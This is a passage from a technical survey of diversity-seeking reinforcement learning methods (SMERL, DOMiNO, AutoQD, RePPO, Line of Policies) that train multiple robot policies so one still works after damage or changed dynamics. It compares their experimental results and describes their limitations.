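- DIAYN, which ignores the task reward;
- SAC+DIAYN, which adds the task reward and the discriminator reward without any threshold;
- robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains one policy while an adversary pushes on the robot's torso and feet.

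Each method was trained with three random seeds. Across all nine combinations of robot and perturbation, SMERL did at least as well as SAC with either one policy or five. Its returns also fell more slowly as the perturbations grew. DIAYN only occasionally solved the task.

SAC+DIAYN was a stronger baseline. It beat SMERL when Walker's motors failed and, to some degree, when Walker met an obstacle. In the other tests it was comparable or worse. The threshold therefore helped overall, but simply adding the two rewards was sometimes enough.

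RARL handled forces and motor failures better than a single SAC policy did, but handled obstacles worse. This fits its training, in which the adversary pushed the robot but never put anything in its way. SMERL was more consistent across the tests, but it had the advantage of trying five policies in each changed environment and keeping the best, while RARL had only one. A comparison with five RARL policies would have been fairer, but training them would have taken a lot of computation, since RARL needed five times as many training steps as SAC to match it on the original task.

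In most of the tests, every method failed under the largest perturbations. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the first condition of their theory. For Walker under a force, they estimated how far the best policy for each changed environment falls short of the optimal return in the original environment. SMERL's performance fell as this shortfall grew. The researchers did not similarly check the second condition, which even a small push violates slightly because it changes where the joint goes next.

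The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the graphs. The shaded bands around the curves cover half a standard deviation either side of the mean. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval would be about five times as wide. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the test environments had been designed to suit the method, and asked how much it gained over domain randomisation or adversarial training. The comparison with RARL partly addresses adversarial training, but the experiments include no policy trained with domain randomisation. All the experiments were in simulation, and Kumar and colleagues warn that some of the policies may behave unreliably in the real world.

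### Choosing among the five policies

The same reviewer asked for each policy's results separately, to rule out the possibility that the best policy in training was also the best everywhere else. The published paper includes them for one seed. The table below shows how the five HalfCheetah policies performed as the force on the joint increased. Returns closer to zero are better, and the last column gives the gain from choosing the best policy after the change instead of keeping policy 5, the best in training.

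| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Gain over policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 0 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 0 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 | 201.4 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 | 385.8 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 | 144.2 |
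| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 | 44.2 |

At a force of 100, the policies still perform similarly and policy 5 is the best. At 300, policy 4 is the worst, although it came second in training. Policy 3 is the worst with no force and the best at 500. An operator who relied on the training results would have chosen badly at both 300 and 500.

Policy 3's poor return of −133.1 with no force may partly be bad luck, since it scored −87.5 at a force of 100 and between −71.9 and −88.2 in tests with an obstacle and no force. If −133.1 is typical, however, the policy breaks the near-optimality constraint. If policy 5's return is taken as the best known, a threshold 10% lower would be about −79.5, which only policies 4 and 5 reach. The bonus encourages policies to meet the constraint but does not guarantee that they will.

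Hopper is a cleaner example of what SMERL is supposed to achieve. Its five policies earned between 612.6 and 663.9 in training, so all were within 8% of the best. At a force of 90, the policy that had been best in training dropped to 191.0. Another policy, which had earned about 5% less in training, still earned 635.2, more than three times as much.

The benefit is much smaller in other tests. With HalfCheetah, the policy that was best in training was also the best at every obstacle height, and it did slightly better with an obstacle than without one. With Walker, the policy that was best in training remained the best up to a force of 50. Across the 30 published combinations of robot, perturbation and strength, not counting the undisturbed cases, the policy that was best in training was still the best in 16. Training rank is a better guide than chance, which would give 6 out of 30, but it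 often fails when the perturbation is strong.

The Walker results also raise doubt about whether the trials select the policy that best resists pushes. One policy earned 19.4 at a force of 50 but 513.9 at a force of 70. Another earned 243.4 at 30, 656.1 at 50 and 54.7 at 70. If these policies differed mainly in how well they resist a push, a stronger push should not make them do better. The push always starts at step 10, so the result may depend on the robot's posture at that moment. If so, a policy chosen in five trials would work well only if the next push came at the same time and with the same strength.

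### Results in later comparisons

Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods, including SMERL and MAP-Elites, in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*. No method was best in every environment, and the quality-diversity methods were less sensitive to their settings than those based on a discriminator. When they altered the robots' actuators by less than 25%, SMERL did better than adding the two rewards. With changes above 60%, it did no better and sometimes worse. This roughly fits SMERL's theory, since a policy that is nearly optimal on the unaltered robot is most likely to help when the change is small.

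*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) introduced QDAC, which trains one network to carry out many specified behaviours, such as keeping each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. In tests with ten seeds, QDAC did better than SMERL when the friction under Walker's feet changed, and a version that also learns a model of the environment did better than SMERL at getting a simulated humanoid over hurdles.

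SMERL did badly in a 2025 adaptation test by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis. They changed the friction or body mass of a simulated two-legged walker and added up the return of each method's best policy over the range of changes. SMERL scored 496 for friction and 71 for mass, compared with 1,430 and 296 for their own method, AutoQD. But AutoQD's best policy was chosen from a far larger population than SMERL's ten policies, and an operator would need many more trials to find it.

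SMERL had also failed to learn the task properly. Before any change, its ten policies had an average return of −51, although the best reached 191. The result is therefore weak evidence about policies that really are near-optimal. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had used SMERL's default settings, except that they doubled the number of policies, enlarged the network and trained for longer. On other tasks, SMERL was good at finding a single strong policy. Its best policy had the highest return of the six methods on four of the six tasks in the main comparison (the paper's text gives five, but its detailed results show four).

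The same test suggests that a varied population can do worse after a change than a nearly uniform one if most of its policies are poor. Most of SMERL's policies could hardly walk. DvD-ES, another method that trains a small population, produced ten competent but almost identical policies. Its effective number of distinct policies was 1.06, against 5.54 for SMERL. The DvD-ES policies had an average return of 182 before the change and did better than SMERL's after it, with returns of 1,204 when friction changed and 114 when mass changed.

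*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) found the opposite imbalance. When SMERL used settings that had worked for a different number of policies, all the policies pursued the task reward at the expense of variety. DOMiNO avoids this manual tuning by using Lagrange multipliers to adjust the balance during training, but this does not always produce more variety. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), DOMiNO performed about as well as SMERL, with a diversity score of only 0.01.

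## DOMiNO and AutoQD: measuring diversity by the states a policy visits

SMERL gives two policies nearly the full diversity reward once its discriminator can distinguish them, even if they differ very little. DOMiNO and AutoQD measure how far apart policies are, using the states they visit and the actions they take there. DOMiNO rewards this distance while training a small population, often of ten policies, whose returns must all stay close to the best. AutoQD uses the distance to fill a large repertoire without a hand-written behaviour descriptor.

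### Occupancy measures and expected features

The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy is the share of its steps in which it is in state s and takes action a. A common version gives later steps slightly less weight:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here γ is a number just below one, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

As a small example, take a two-legged robot and record only which feet touch the ground. Three gaits might divide their time as follows:

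| Gait | Left foot only | Right foot only | Both feet | Neither foot | Expected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Hopping on both legs | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Hopping on the left leg | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0) |

The four middle columns give a simplified occupancy measure that leaves out the actions. A real robot has too many states to list, so DOMiNO describes each state by a vector of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and averages them over the policy's steps. These averages are the policy's expected features, ψ = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a). This example has one feature for each of the two feet, equal to 1 when the foot is down and 0 otherwise. When the robot walks, its left foot is down for 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of the time. The damaged hexapod's descriptor consisted of the same kind of averages, one for each of its six feet.

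Averaging loses information. For example, walking and hopping on both legs have different occupancy measures but the same expected features, so a method that uses only these two averages cannot distinguish them.

The occupancy measure itself describes behaviour much more completely. A policy's average reward per step is Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward on any task. One can also work out the policy from it. If a robot spends 10% of its steps in some state, and takes a certain action there in 8% of all steps, it chooses that action 80% of the time in that state.

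Both of these facts assume that the dynamics stay the same. After a joint fails, the same policy visits different states, so its occupancy measure changes along with its reward. The occupancy measure also determines a policy's behaviour only in the states it visits. A fault often puts the robot into states it never reached in training, where two policies with identical occupancy measures may act differently. A large distance between two policies therefore shows that they move an undamaged robot differently, but not that either will work on a damaged one.

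### How DOMiNO pushes policies apart

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality) in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. Like SMERL, it trains one network whose latent variable selects one of n policies. Its first measure of diversity is

½ · Σᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

where j is the policy whose expected features are closest to those of policy i. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, the population cannot score well by splitting into two tight clusters that are far apart.

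To maximise this by reinforcement learning, DOMiNO needs a reward for each step. Suppose policy i visits a state slightly more often, so that d(s, a) rises by a small amount δ. Its expected features then move by δ · φ(s, a). If the neighbour stays where it is, half the squared distance between them changes by about δ · φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ). The reward is the part that multiplies δ:

r_div(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

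In the two-legged example, let policy i have expected features (0.6, 0.4) and its nearest neighbour (0.5, 0.6), so the difference is (0.1, −0.2). A step with only the left foot down earns 0.1, a step with only the right foot down earns −0.2, and a step with both feet down earns −0.1. Policy i already uses its right foot less than its neighbour does, and this reward encourages it to use that foot even less. If policy i is also the closest policy to the neighbour, the neighbour's reward encourages the opposite.

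This reward needs no discriminator, and it keeps growing as the policies move apart. But if two policies have the same expected features, the reward is zero in every state, so they can only start to separate through chance differences. Features with a larger numerical range also affect the reward more.

The main experiments used the positions and velocities of the body's joints as features. In a task where a simulated two-legged walker had to stand, DOMiNO found ten ways to do it, including standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. Zahavy and colleagues also tried features taken from inside the policy network. The resulting policies were still diverse in joint positions and velocities, scoring 1.01 compared with 1.21 for policies trained on those features directly.

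### Keeping every policy near the best return

On its own, the diversity reward would also favour different ways of falling over. DOMiNO therefore solves a constrained Markov decision process, in which policies maximise one quantity while keeping another above a limit:

maximise diversity subject to vᵢ ≥ α · v* for every policy i

Here vᵢ is the average task reward of policy i, v* is the best known value, and α is the fraction of v* that every policy must achieve. With α = 0.9, each policy's average reward may be at most 10% below v*.

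The first policy in the population receives only the task reward, and its performance provides the estimate of v*. The user therefore doesn't have to solve the task beforehand, as SMERL requires. The operator also has a policy that gives up no task reward for diversity, and can use it until something breaks.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint by acting as an adjustable price for breaking it. Each policy except the first has its own multiplier μ, and its reward at each step is

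r = σ(μ) · r_task + (1 − σ(μ)) · r_div

The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, which stops the multiplier from growing so large that it disrupts training. The weight starts at 0.5. When the policy's average task reward is above the limit, μ falls and diversity gets more weight, and when it is below, μ rises and the task gets more weight.

Suppose the first policy earns 950 per episode and α is 0.9, so the limit is 855. A policy that earns 900 is above the limit, so the weight on its task reward gradually falls. It changes its gait and slows down until it earns, say, 840, and then the weight starts to rise again. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that policies trained this way end up almost exactly at the limit, so they give up nearly all the return they are allowed to.

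A lower α usually produced more diversity because more policies qualify, but not always when the walker had to walk. Zahavy and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that walking at half the required performance is less stable than walking properly, so there may be fewer distinct ways to do it.

The mathematics behind DOMiNO guarantees good solutions only for convex problems, and maximising the distance between policies is not convex, so the evidence for the method is experimental. With the standing walker, populations of all sizes tested kept roughly the required return at each α.

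### Choosing how much diversity to have

The reward so far always pushes policies further apart. DOMiNO's second version lets the designer set a target distance ℓ₀. It borrows the idea from the Van der Waals force between atoms, which repels them when they are close and attracts them when they are further apart. If ℓ is the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour, the reward is

r_div(s, a) = (1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³) · φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

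The new factor depends only on how ℓ compares with the target:

| Distance to nearest neighbour | Factor | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Half the target | 0.875 | Moves away from its neighbour |
| Equal to the target | 0 | Pursues only the task reward |
| 1.5 times the target | −2.375 | Moves back towards its neighbour |

The difference ψᵢ − ψⱼ also grows with distance, so the pull at 1.5 times the target is about eight times as strong as the push at half the target.

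To test whether this works by itself, Zahavy and colleagues removed the constraint and added the two rewards. With a target of 0.25, the measured diversity was close to 0.25 for every population size. Larger targets were harder to reach. With the largest targets, only populations of ten reached the distance without losing return, because larger populations have to fit more policies into the same space. With the constraint restored, varying both α and ℓ₀ let them control return and diversity almost independently.

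The target limits diversity only in the training environment. Two policies that are 0.25 apart on an undamaged robot may be much further apart once a joint breaks.

Others have since used this reward for the Solo12, a small four-legged robot. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) combines it with several constraints. Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025), in *Dual-Force*, use it to learn from recorded data alone. The distance-based reward doesn't need a discriminator, which is hard to train in that setting. They also require each policy to visit states similar to those an expert visits, instead of requiring it to earn a set return.

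### Is a constraint better than fixed weights?

A simpler method would add the task reward and the diversity reward with fixed weights. The trouble is that a small change in the weights can tip the population from one extreme to the other. Suppose training could produce three populations:

| Population | Return | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 10 |

An operator who wants the most diversity at a return of at least 90 should choose B. But if the score is the return plus c times the diversity, A has the highest score when c is below 8 and C has the highest when c is above 8, so no value of c selects B. A multiplier can do better because it changes the weights during training. If the policies start to move from B towards C, their return drops below 90 and the multiplier shifts weight back to the task reward.

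Zahavy and colleagues compared ways of combining the task and diversity rewards on ten policies for the standing walker. With fixed weights, the population did jump from almost all diversity to almost none. SMERL's threshold, which switches the diversity reward on only when a policy earns enough, could match the constraint with the right settings, but many others gave worse results. The constraint produced good combinations of return and diversity throughout, with only α to set. Every method, including the one labelled SMERL, used DOMiNO's diversity reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether distances work better than a discriminator.

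### DOMiNO after a change in dynamics

The adaptation test used the same simulated walker, which had to stand or walk under five types of perturbation at increasing strengths. Four altered the walker's body or physics, and the fifth made two joints temporarily stop responding every 50 steps. The population had ten policies, with α = 0.9. For each perturbation, Zahavy and colleagues ran every policy for ten episodes, picked the best one, and ran it for another 40 episodes to measure its performance. They repeated this with 20 training seeds and compared the results with those of a single policy trained only on the task.

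DOMiNO did about as well as the single policy under small perturbations, and its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high under larger ones. However, every method's return fell as the perturbations grew, so an agent with twice the baseline's return can still walk poorly.

A fairer comparison is with ten policies that were trained only on the task and went through the same trials. They did no better than the single policy, apparently because all ten had learned the same solution. So the gain in this test came from diversity and not merely from having several policies to choose from.

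This differs from the results of Kumar and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, in which several ordinary policies did better than one. How much separately trained ordinary policies differ probably depends on the task and the training algorithm. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained 32 such policies from different random seeds on each of four simulated robots, and found that they converged on the same behaviour, as measured by how long each foot touched the ground.

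Selection took 100 episodes, ten for each of the ten policies. If each episode lasted 20 seconds, as in the training of Gravina and colleagues' quadruped, the damaged robot would have to run for 33 minutes, plus the time needed to pick it up after falls, whereas the hexapod typically needed eight five-second trials. However, Zahavy and colleagues found that about 30 episodes, three per policy, were enough to beat the single policy, and that further episodes soon added little.

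The test's result also depends on how the settings were chosen. Kumar and colleagues had tuned SMERL partly on a changed environment, which an operator would not have in advance. Zahavy and colleagues chose the settings for all methods in the unchanged environment, for the best combination of return and diversity. For the SMERL-style threshold, they chose a diversity weight of 0.5, with which it did worse than DOMiNO. When they later tried other values, it did about as well as DOMiNO with a weight of 1. The constraint's advantage in adaptation therefore came from removing a setting that is hard to choose beforehand.

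They also tested on BipedalWalker, another simulated two-legged robot, with α lowered to 0.7. When they changed the length and thickness of its legs by up to 35%, performance declined gradually, and the diverse population's performance declined less. Obstacles caused much sharper drops. Diversity helped somewhat with stumps and pits but made no difference on stairs.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* compares DOMiNO with its own method, QDAC, and reports more mixed results. DOMiNO did slightly better than both versions of QDAC when gravity changed for a simulated four-legged robot. It did worse than QDAC when the friction under a two-legged walker changed, and worse than QDAC's model-based version at getting a humanoid over hurdles. Unlike QDAC, DOMiNO learns a fixed number of policies, which the designer chooses before training.

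### AutoQD: from visited states to a repertoire

In MAP-Elites, someone has to write the descriptor that defines how the policies in the repertoire should differ. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis designed AutoQD to derive a descriptor from the policies' occupancy measures instead.

It first has to avoid the information loss of simple averages. Suppose one policy swings a leg between −10° and +10° and another between −40° and +40°, and each spends half its time at each end. The average angle is zero for both. But if the feature is the cosine of twice the angle, the averages are cos 20° = 0.94 and cos 80° = 0.17, so the two policies are easy to tell apart.

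AutoQD uses 100 such cosines, known as random Fourier features:

φₖ(s, a) = √(2/D) · cos(wₖ · [s; a] + bₖ)

Here [s; a] is the list of all the numbers in the state and the action, and D is the number of features. AutoQD draws the weights wₖ and offsets bₖ at random before training and keeps them fixed, so each feature responds to a different random combination of state and action. It then runs a policy for five episodes and averages each feature over the steps, with slightly less weight on later steps. The 100 averages are the policy's embedding, a point in 100-dimensional space.

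The distance between two policies' embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy between their occupancy measures. This discrepancy measures how different two distributions are, and in the form used here it is zero only if they are identical. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the chance of the approximation being off by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially as one adds episodes and features. In practice, AutoQD still did fairly well on BipedalWalker with only ten features.

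A grid over 100 dimensions would have far too many cells, so AutoQD reduces the embeddings to four numbers by weighted principal component analysis:

1. Give each policy in the repertoire a weight that rises with its return, with a small minimum so that every policy counts.
2. Find the four directions in which the weighted embeddings vary most.
3. Record each policy's position along these four directions. This is its behaviour descriptor.
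4. Rescale each number so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1.

The descriptor defines a grid with ten cells along each of its four directions, or 10,000 cells in all. A search algorithm called CMA-MAE fills the grid by drawing new policies from a probability distribution over network parameters and shifting the distribution towards policies that improve the repertoire. As the repertoire grows, AutoQD recalculates the directions five times in a run of 500 rounds.

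The weighting makes AutoQD search for variety among the better policies, but this can be a problem early in the search. If the best policies only keep the robot upright, the main directions will capture different ways of standing still. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found no significant difference when they removed the weighting on one task, but they did see the search converge early to certain kinds of movement. On HalfCheetah, many policies slid forwards with small, rapid leg movements. On Walker2d, most policies differed mainly in how they used the lowest joints, and a hand-written descriptor based on foot contact produced more variety. A population like that may offer few alternatives when one of those joints fails.

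### AutoQD with changed friction and mass

SMERL's low totals for changed friction and mass come from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's comparison of six methods on BipedalWalker. The table lists each method's totals beside its population's results before any change. Each total is the sum of the returns of the method's best policy over the range of changes. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora also learn their descriptors, by training a network to compress the states a policy visits into a few numbers.

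| Method | Effective number of distinct policies | Mean return before the change | Best return before the change | Total with changed friction | Total with changed mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | −33 | 239 | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | −48 | 254 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | −9 | 251 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 182 | 196 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | −51 | 191 | 496 | 71 |
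| Foot-contact descriptor | 1.6 | 2 | 7 | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD came first in both tests, even though its best policy before the change was slightly worse than those of Aurora and LSTM-Aurora. The greater variety among its policies may have helped. But it led the next best method by only about 9% in each test, and the published error bands cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so a different training run might reverse the order.

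More diversity did not always mean better adaptation, since the nearly identical DvD-ES policies came within 16% of AutoQD when friction changed. The foot-contact descriptor did worst, but the best policy in that repertoire could barely walk even before the dynamics changed, so its result is weak evidence about hand-written descriptors in general.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also counted the policies that still earned at least 90% of the best return any method had achieved before the change. AutoQD's population consistently had the most. At a 70% threshold, LSTM-Aurora had more than AutoQD when friction was up to three times normal. These counts favour large populations, and DvD-ES and SMERL had only ten policies each.

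Most of AutoQD's policies did badly after a change. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis consider this natural in a diverse population and argue that only a subset needs to perform well. The plots of returns after the change support this, since AutoQD had a low average but more policies with high returns than DvD-ES. However, the plots omit every policy with a negative return, so they understate how many failed. Many of the policies were also poor before the change. AutoQD has no near-optimality constraint, and its population's average return was −33 even on the unchanged robot.

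### Finding the policies that still work

In these tests, a simulator ran every policy in the changed environment. An operator with one damaged robot could try only a few, as with the hexapod's repertoire.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis explain why good policies become rare in a large repertoire. If half of the range along each direction of the descriptor contains good policies, then half of the repertoire is good with one direction, but only (1/2)⁴, or one policy in 16, is good with four. If one in 16 still worked after a change, an operator who picked policies at random would need 47 trials for a 95% chance of finding one that worked. If only one in 100 still worked, the operator would need 299.

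An operator could start by leaving out the policies that could not do the task even before the change. To choose examples for their illustrations, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis kept the top 20% of policies by return, started with the best, and repeatedly added the one furthest from those already chosen until they had ten. The same procedure could produce a shortlist for the robot, with as many candidates as DOMiNO has. But the shortlist may omit the few policies that would have worked after the change.

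Another option is the hexapod's search, which treats each trial as evidence about similar policies. AutoQD provides the descriptor and simulated return that this search needs for every policy. Its descriptors also vary little between episodes, usually much less than those of the other methods. But the search works only if policies with similar descriptors also perform similarly after the damage. URSA has used this search on a real quadruped with descriptors it learned itself, whereas the AutoQD experiments were all in simulation and did not include a search with a limited number of trials.

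A third possibility is to train fewer policies. Hedayatian and colleagues note that repertoire methods return thousands of policies, many of which fail at the task. Their method, RePPO, trains a population of 32 with a reward much like DOMiNO's, which pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbours. This repulsion weakens with distance but never becomes attraction. Followed exactly, their objective would sometimes reward a policy for doing the task worse if that helped it move to a less crowded region. This made training very unstable, so RePPO always gives the task reward its full weight.

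On four simulated robots, RePPO achieved the best combined score for return and diversity, though one repertoire method matched it on HalfCheetah. Its policies were slower on average than ordinary ones, but its best policy was close to the best ordinary one. Trying all 32 policies once, at 20 seconds each, would take about 11 minutes. Hedayatian and colleagues mention adaptation to changing conditions only as a possible use, and did not test whether any of the policies would still work on a damaged robot.

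## Line of Policies: differences in parameters instead of behaviour

The methods described so far all select or reward policies that behave differently on the undamaged robot. In 2021, Gaya and colleagues objected that a reward for being different can push policies towards worse ways of doing the task, and that a discriminator has settings that are hard to tune when nobody knows what will break. Their method, Line of Policies (LoP), trains every policy only to do the task well, and makes the policies differ in their parameters.

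### Two sensors that agree until one fails

Suppose a robot has two redundant sensors that both measure the tilt of its body, x, and it stays upright if the motor command is −2x. Policy A uses only the first sensor and policy B only the second. As long as the sensors agree, A and B take the same action in every state, so a discriminator can only guess which one is acting, and the distances that DOMiNO and AutoQD measure between them are zero. If the first sensor then fails and reads zero, A stops correcting the tilt, but B still corrects it.

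The parameters of A are (−2, 0) and those of B are (0, −2), one number for each sensor. LoP mixes two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

θ = z · θ₁ + (1 − z) · θ₂

where z lies between 0 and 1. If θ₁ is A and θ₂ is B, the mixtures give these commands:

| z | Parameters | Both sensors work | First sensor reads zero | Second sensor reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 0) | −2x | 0 | −2x |
| 0.75 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −2x | −0.5x | −1.5x |
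| 0.5 | (−1, −1) | −2x | −x | −x |
| 0.25 | (−0.5, −1.5) | −2x | −1.5x | −0.5x |
| 0 | (0, −2) | −2x | −2x | 0 |

All five policies are identical in training, and at least one still works whichever sensor fails.

The example covers faulty sensors better than changed physics. If the motor loses half its strength, the sensors still agree, so all five policies give the same command and choosing between them doesn't help. LoP can help with such a change only if its policies act differently in states that rarely came up in training. Gaya and colleagues expect neural networks with different parameters to do this, but only experiments can show whether they do.

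### Training every point on the line

In LoP, θ₁ and θ₂ are two complete sets of network parameters, and training maximises

E_z[R(π_θ)] − β · cos²(θ₁, θ₂)

The first term is the average return of the mixtures, with every z equally likely. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the cosine similarity of θ₁ and θ₂, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles, like (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Without the penalty, θ₁ and θ₂ could become equal, and the line would shrink to a single policy.

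Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw several values of z at random and compute the mixture for each.
2. Run these policies in the training environment.
3. Update θ₁ and θ₂ with a standard algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise the returns and lower the penalty. An episode run with z = 0.75 affects θ₁ three times as strongly as θ₂.
4. Update the critic, a separate network that predicts returns. It receives z as an extra input because different mixtures may earn different returns.

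After the dynamics change, the operator picks K evenly spaced values of z, runs each mixture for one episode (or ten episodes if the environment is random) and keeps the best. The operator can choose K after training, whereas SMERL and DOMiNO fix the number of policies beforehand. On the simulated robots, training a line took about as many environment steps as training one policy.

Training two policies separately and then mixing their weights would probably fail. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that the midpoint between two independently trained networks often performs very badly, unless the networks shared their early training or their neurons are first reordered to match. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a humanoid robot in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*. They trained a second network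 to imitate a working policy, starting from the same initial weights. Mixtures of the two networks could not perform the motion, although each network could on its own.

The penalty is easy to satisfy. Two random lists of thousands of numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, and Gaya and colleagues report that the penalty always reached zero by the end of training. Their results tables include no run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much it contributes. Different parameters also don't guarantee a different policy, since reordering the neurons in a network changes its list of parameters but not its output.

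There is better evidence that points along a path of good networks differ. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), they make different predictions on new data. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) mixed two versions of a code-writing model. The share of problems solved barely changed along the line between them, but the failures gradually shifted from programs that exceeded resource limits to programs that gave wrong answers. A population for adaptation needs this combination of similar performance and different failures.

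### Two rivals that reward different behaviour

Gaya and colleagues compared LoP with two methods that encourage different behaviour. One of these, DIAYN+R, adds the discriminator reward to the task reward, like SAC+DIAYN in the SMERL tests, and weights the discriminator reward by β. They left out SMERL because its threshold requires the return of a complete episode, which doesn't suit PPO well, and because it did no better than a well-tuned DIAYN+R in preliminary tests.

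The other rival comes from Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning by Maximizing State-Action-Based Mutual Information*. DIAYN's discriminator sees only states, so it misses some differences. For example, if a robot drives round a loop clockwise under one policy and anticlockwise under another, it visits the same positions equally often, and a discriminator that sees only positions cannot tell the policies apart. Osa and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the action as well, and maximise

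E[R] + E[log q(z|s, a)]

Because the action is now an input to the discriminator, training can adjust the policy directly towards actions that make z easier to guess. DIAYN instead uses the discriminator's output as a reward, and errors in estimating future rewards can make the policy worse. Osa and colleagues also give more weight to actions with a high estimated return, so their method, unlike SMERL, doesn't require the best return to be known in advance.

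They tested their method on four altered versions of a simulated two-legged walker, with 25 trial episodes for each. With discrete latent values, its average return was 25% to 89% higher than SMERL's. But the standard deviations were between 783 and 964, on average returns of 804 to 1,685. Osa and colleagues say this is because some training runs happen to produce a gait that suits the altered walker and others don't. They also trained versions with a continuous latent variable, which gives infinitely many policies. One version's gait changed smoothly from hopping on one leg to walking on two, but its average return after adaptation was lower than the discrete version's on all four walkers.

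### Results in changed environments

The main tests used two simulated robots. HalfCheetah had 16 variants, with body parts 25% larger and heavier or smaller and lighter, and with gravity or friction altered by 25% or 50%. The four-legged Ant had eight variants with altered gravity or friction, and seven in which between 5% and 35% of its inputs read zero. The other tasks were simpler control problems, mazes and a video game. The table gives average returns over the variants of each task after trying ten policies:

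| Task (number of variants) | Single policy | DIAYN+R | DIAYN+R, continuous z | Osa and colleagues | LoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (16) | 7,697 | 9,680 | – | 9,547 | 10,589 |
| Ant (15) | 3,338 | 3,759 | – | 4,020 | 4,031 |
| CartPole (6) | 143.4 | 168.1 | 156.1 | – | 149.9 |
| Acrobot (6) | −99.7 | −97.0 | −93.6 | – | −93.2 |
| Pendulum (3) | −52.7 | −47.1 | −44.0 | – | −28.9 |
| MiniGrid mazes (6) | 0.169 | 0.248 | 0.443 | – | 0.447 |
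| ProcGen video game (3) | 11.09 | 11.45 | – | – | 16.38 |

LoP came first everywhere except on CartPole, although its lead was tiny on Ant, Acrobot and the mazes. It was also at a disadvantage in tuning, since Gaya and colleagues report that they chose β for the rival methods using results from the test environments, which an operator could not do, but set LoP's β to 1 without tuning. The Ant figure for DIAYN+R is an exception, because their detailed results show a higher score of 3,833 with a smaller β, but this is still below LoP's.

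On HalfCheetah, LoP's average return was 38% higher than the single policy's and 9% higher than DIAYN+R's. Its returns also varied less across the ten training runs, with a standard deviation between about 150 and 1,000, depending on the variant, while the other two methods' was often between 1,000 and 2,000. Averaging over the 16 variants does little to reduce the uncertainty from this variation, because the same ten training runs were tested on every variant.

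Gaya and colleagues also tried five independently trained policies on HalfCheetah and kept the best for each variant. These averaged 9,410, compared with 10,413 for LoP with five candidates, so about three fifths of LoP's gain over a single policy could come from having five policies to choose from. Encouraging different behaviour added almost nothing to this gain. The method of Osa and colleagues averaged 9,465, and DIAYN+R did slightly worse than the independently trained policies, at 9,114. However, the five independently trained policies needed five times as much training.

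LoP did not need many trials. Its average return on HalfCheetah rose only from 10,413 with five candidates to 10,691 with twenty. DIAYN+R got worse when it went from ten policies to twenty, since it had to train all of them to be different. Mixing three sets of parameters instead of two didn't help LoP.

The choice of z could still matter a lot. When Gaya and colleagues made HalfCheetah's torso 50% larger and heavier, only the midpoint of the line, of the candidates shown, kept it upright. The two ends were rarely the best choice in the other HalfCheetah variants either. They are the best in the example with two sensors, so that example is a poor guide to how LoP performs under changed physics.

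### Sensor failures, strong gravity and long poles

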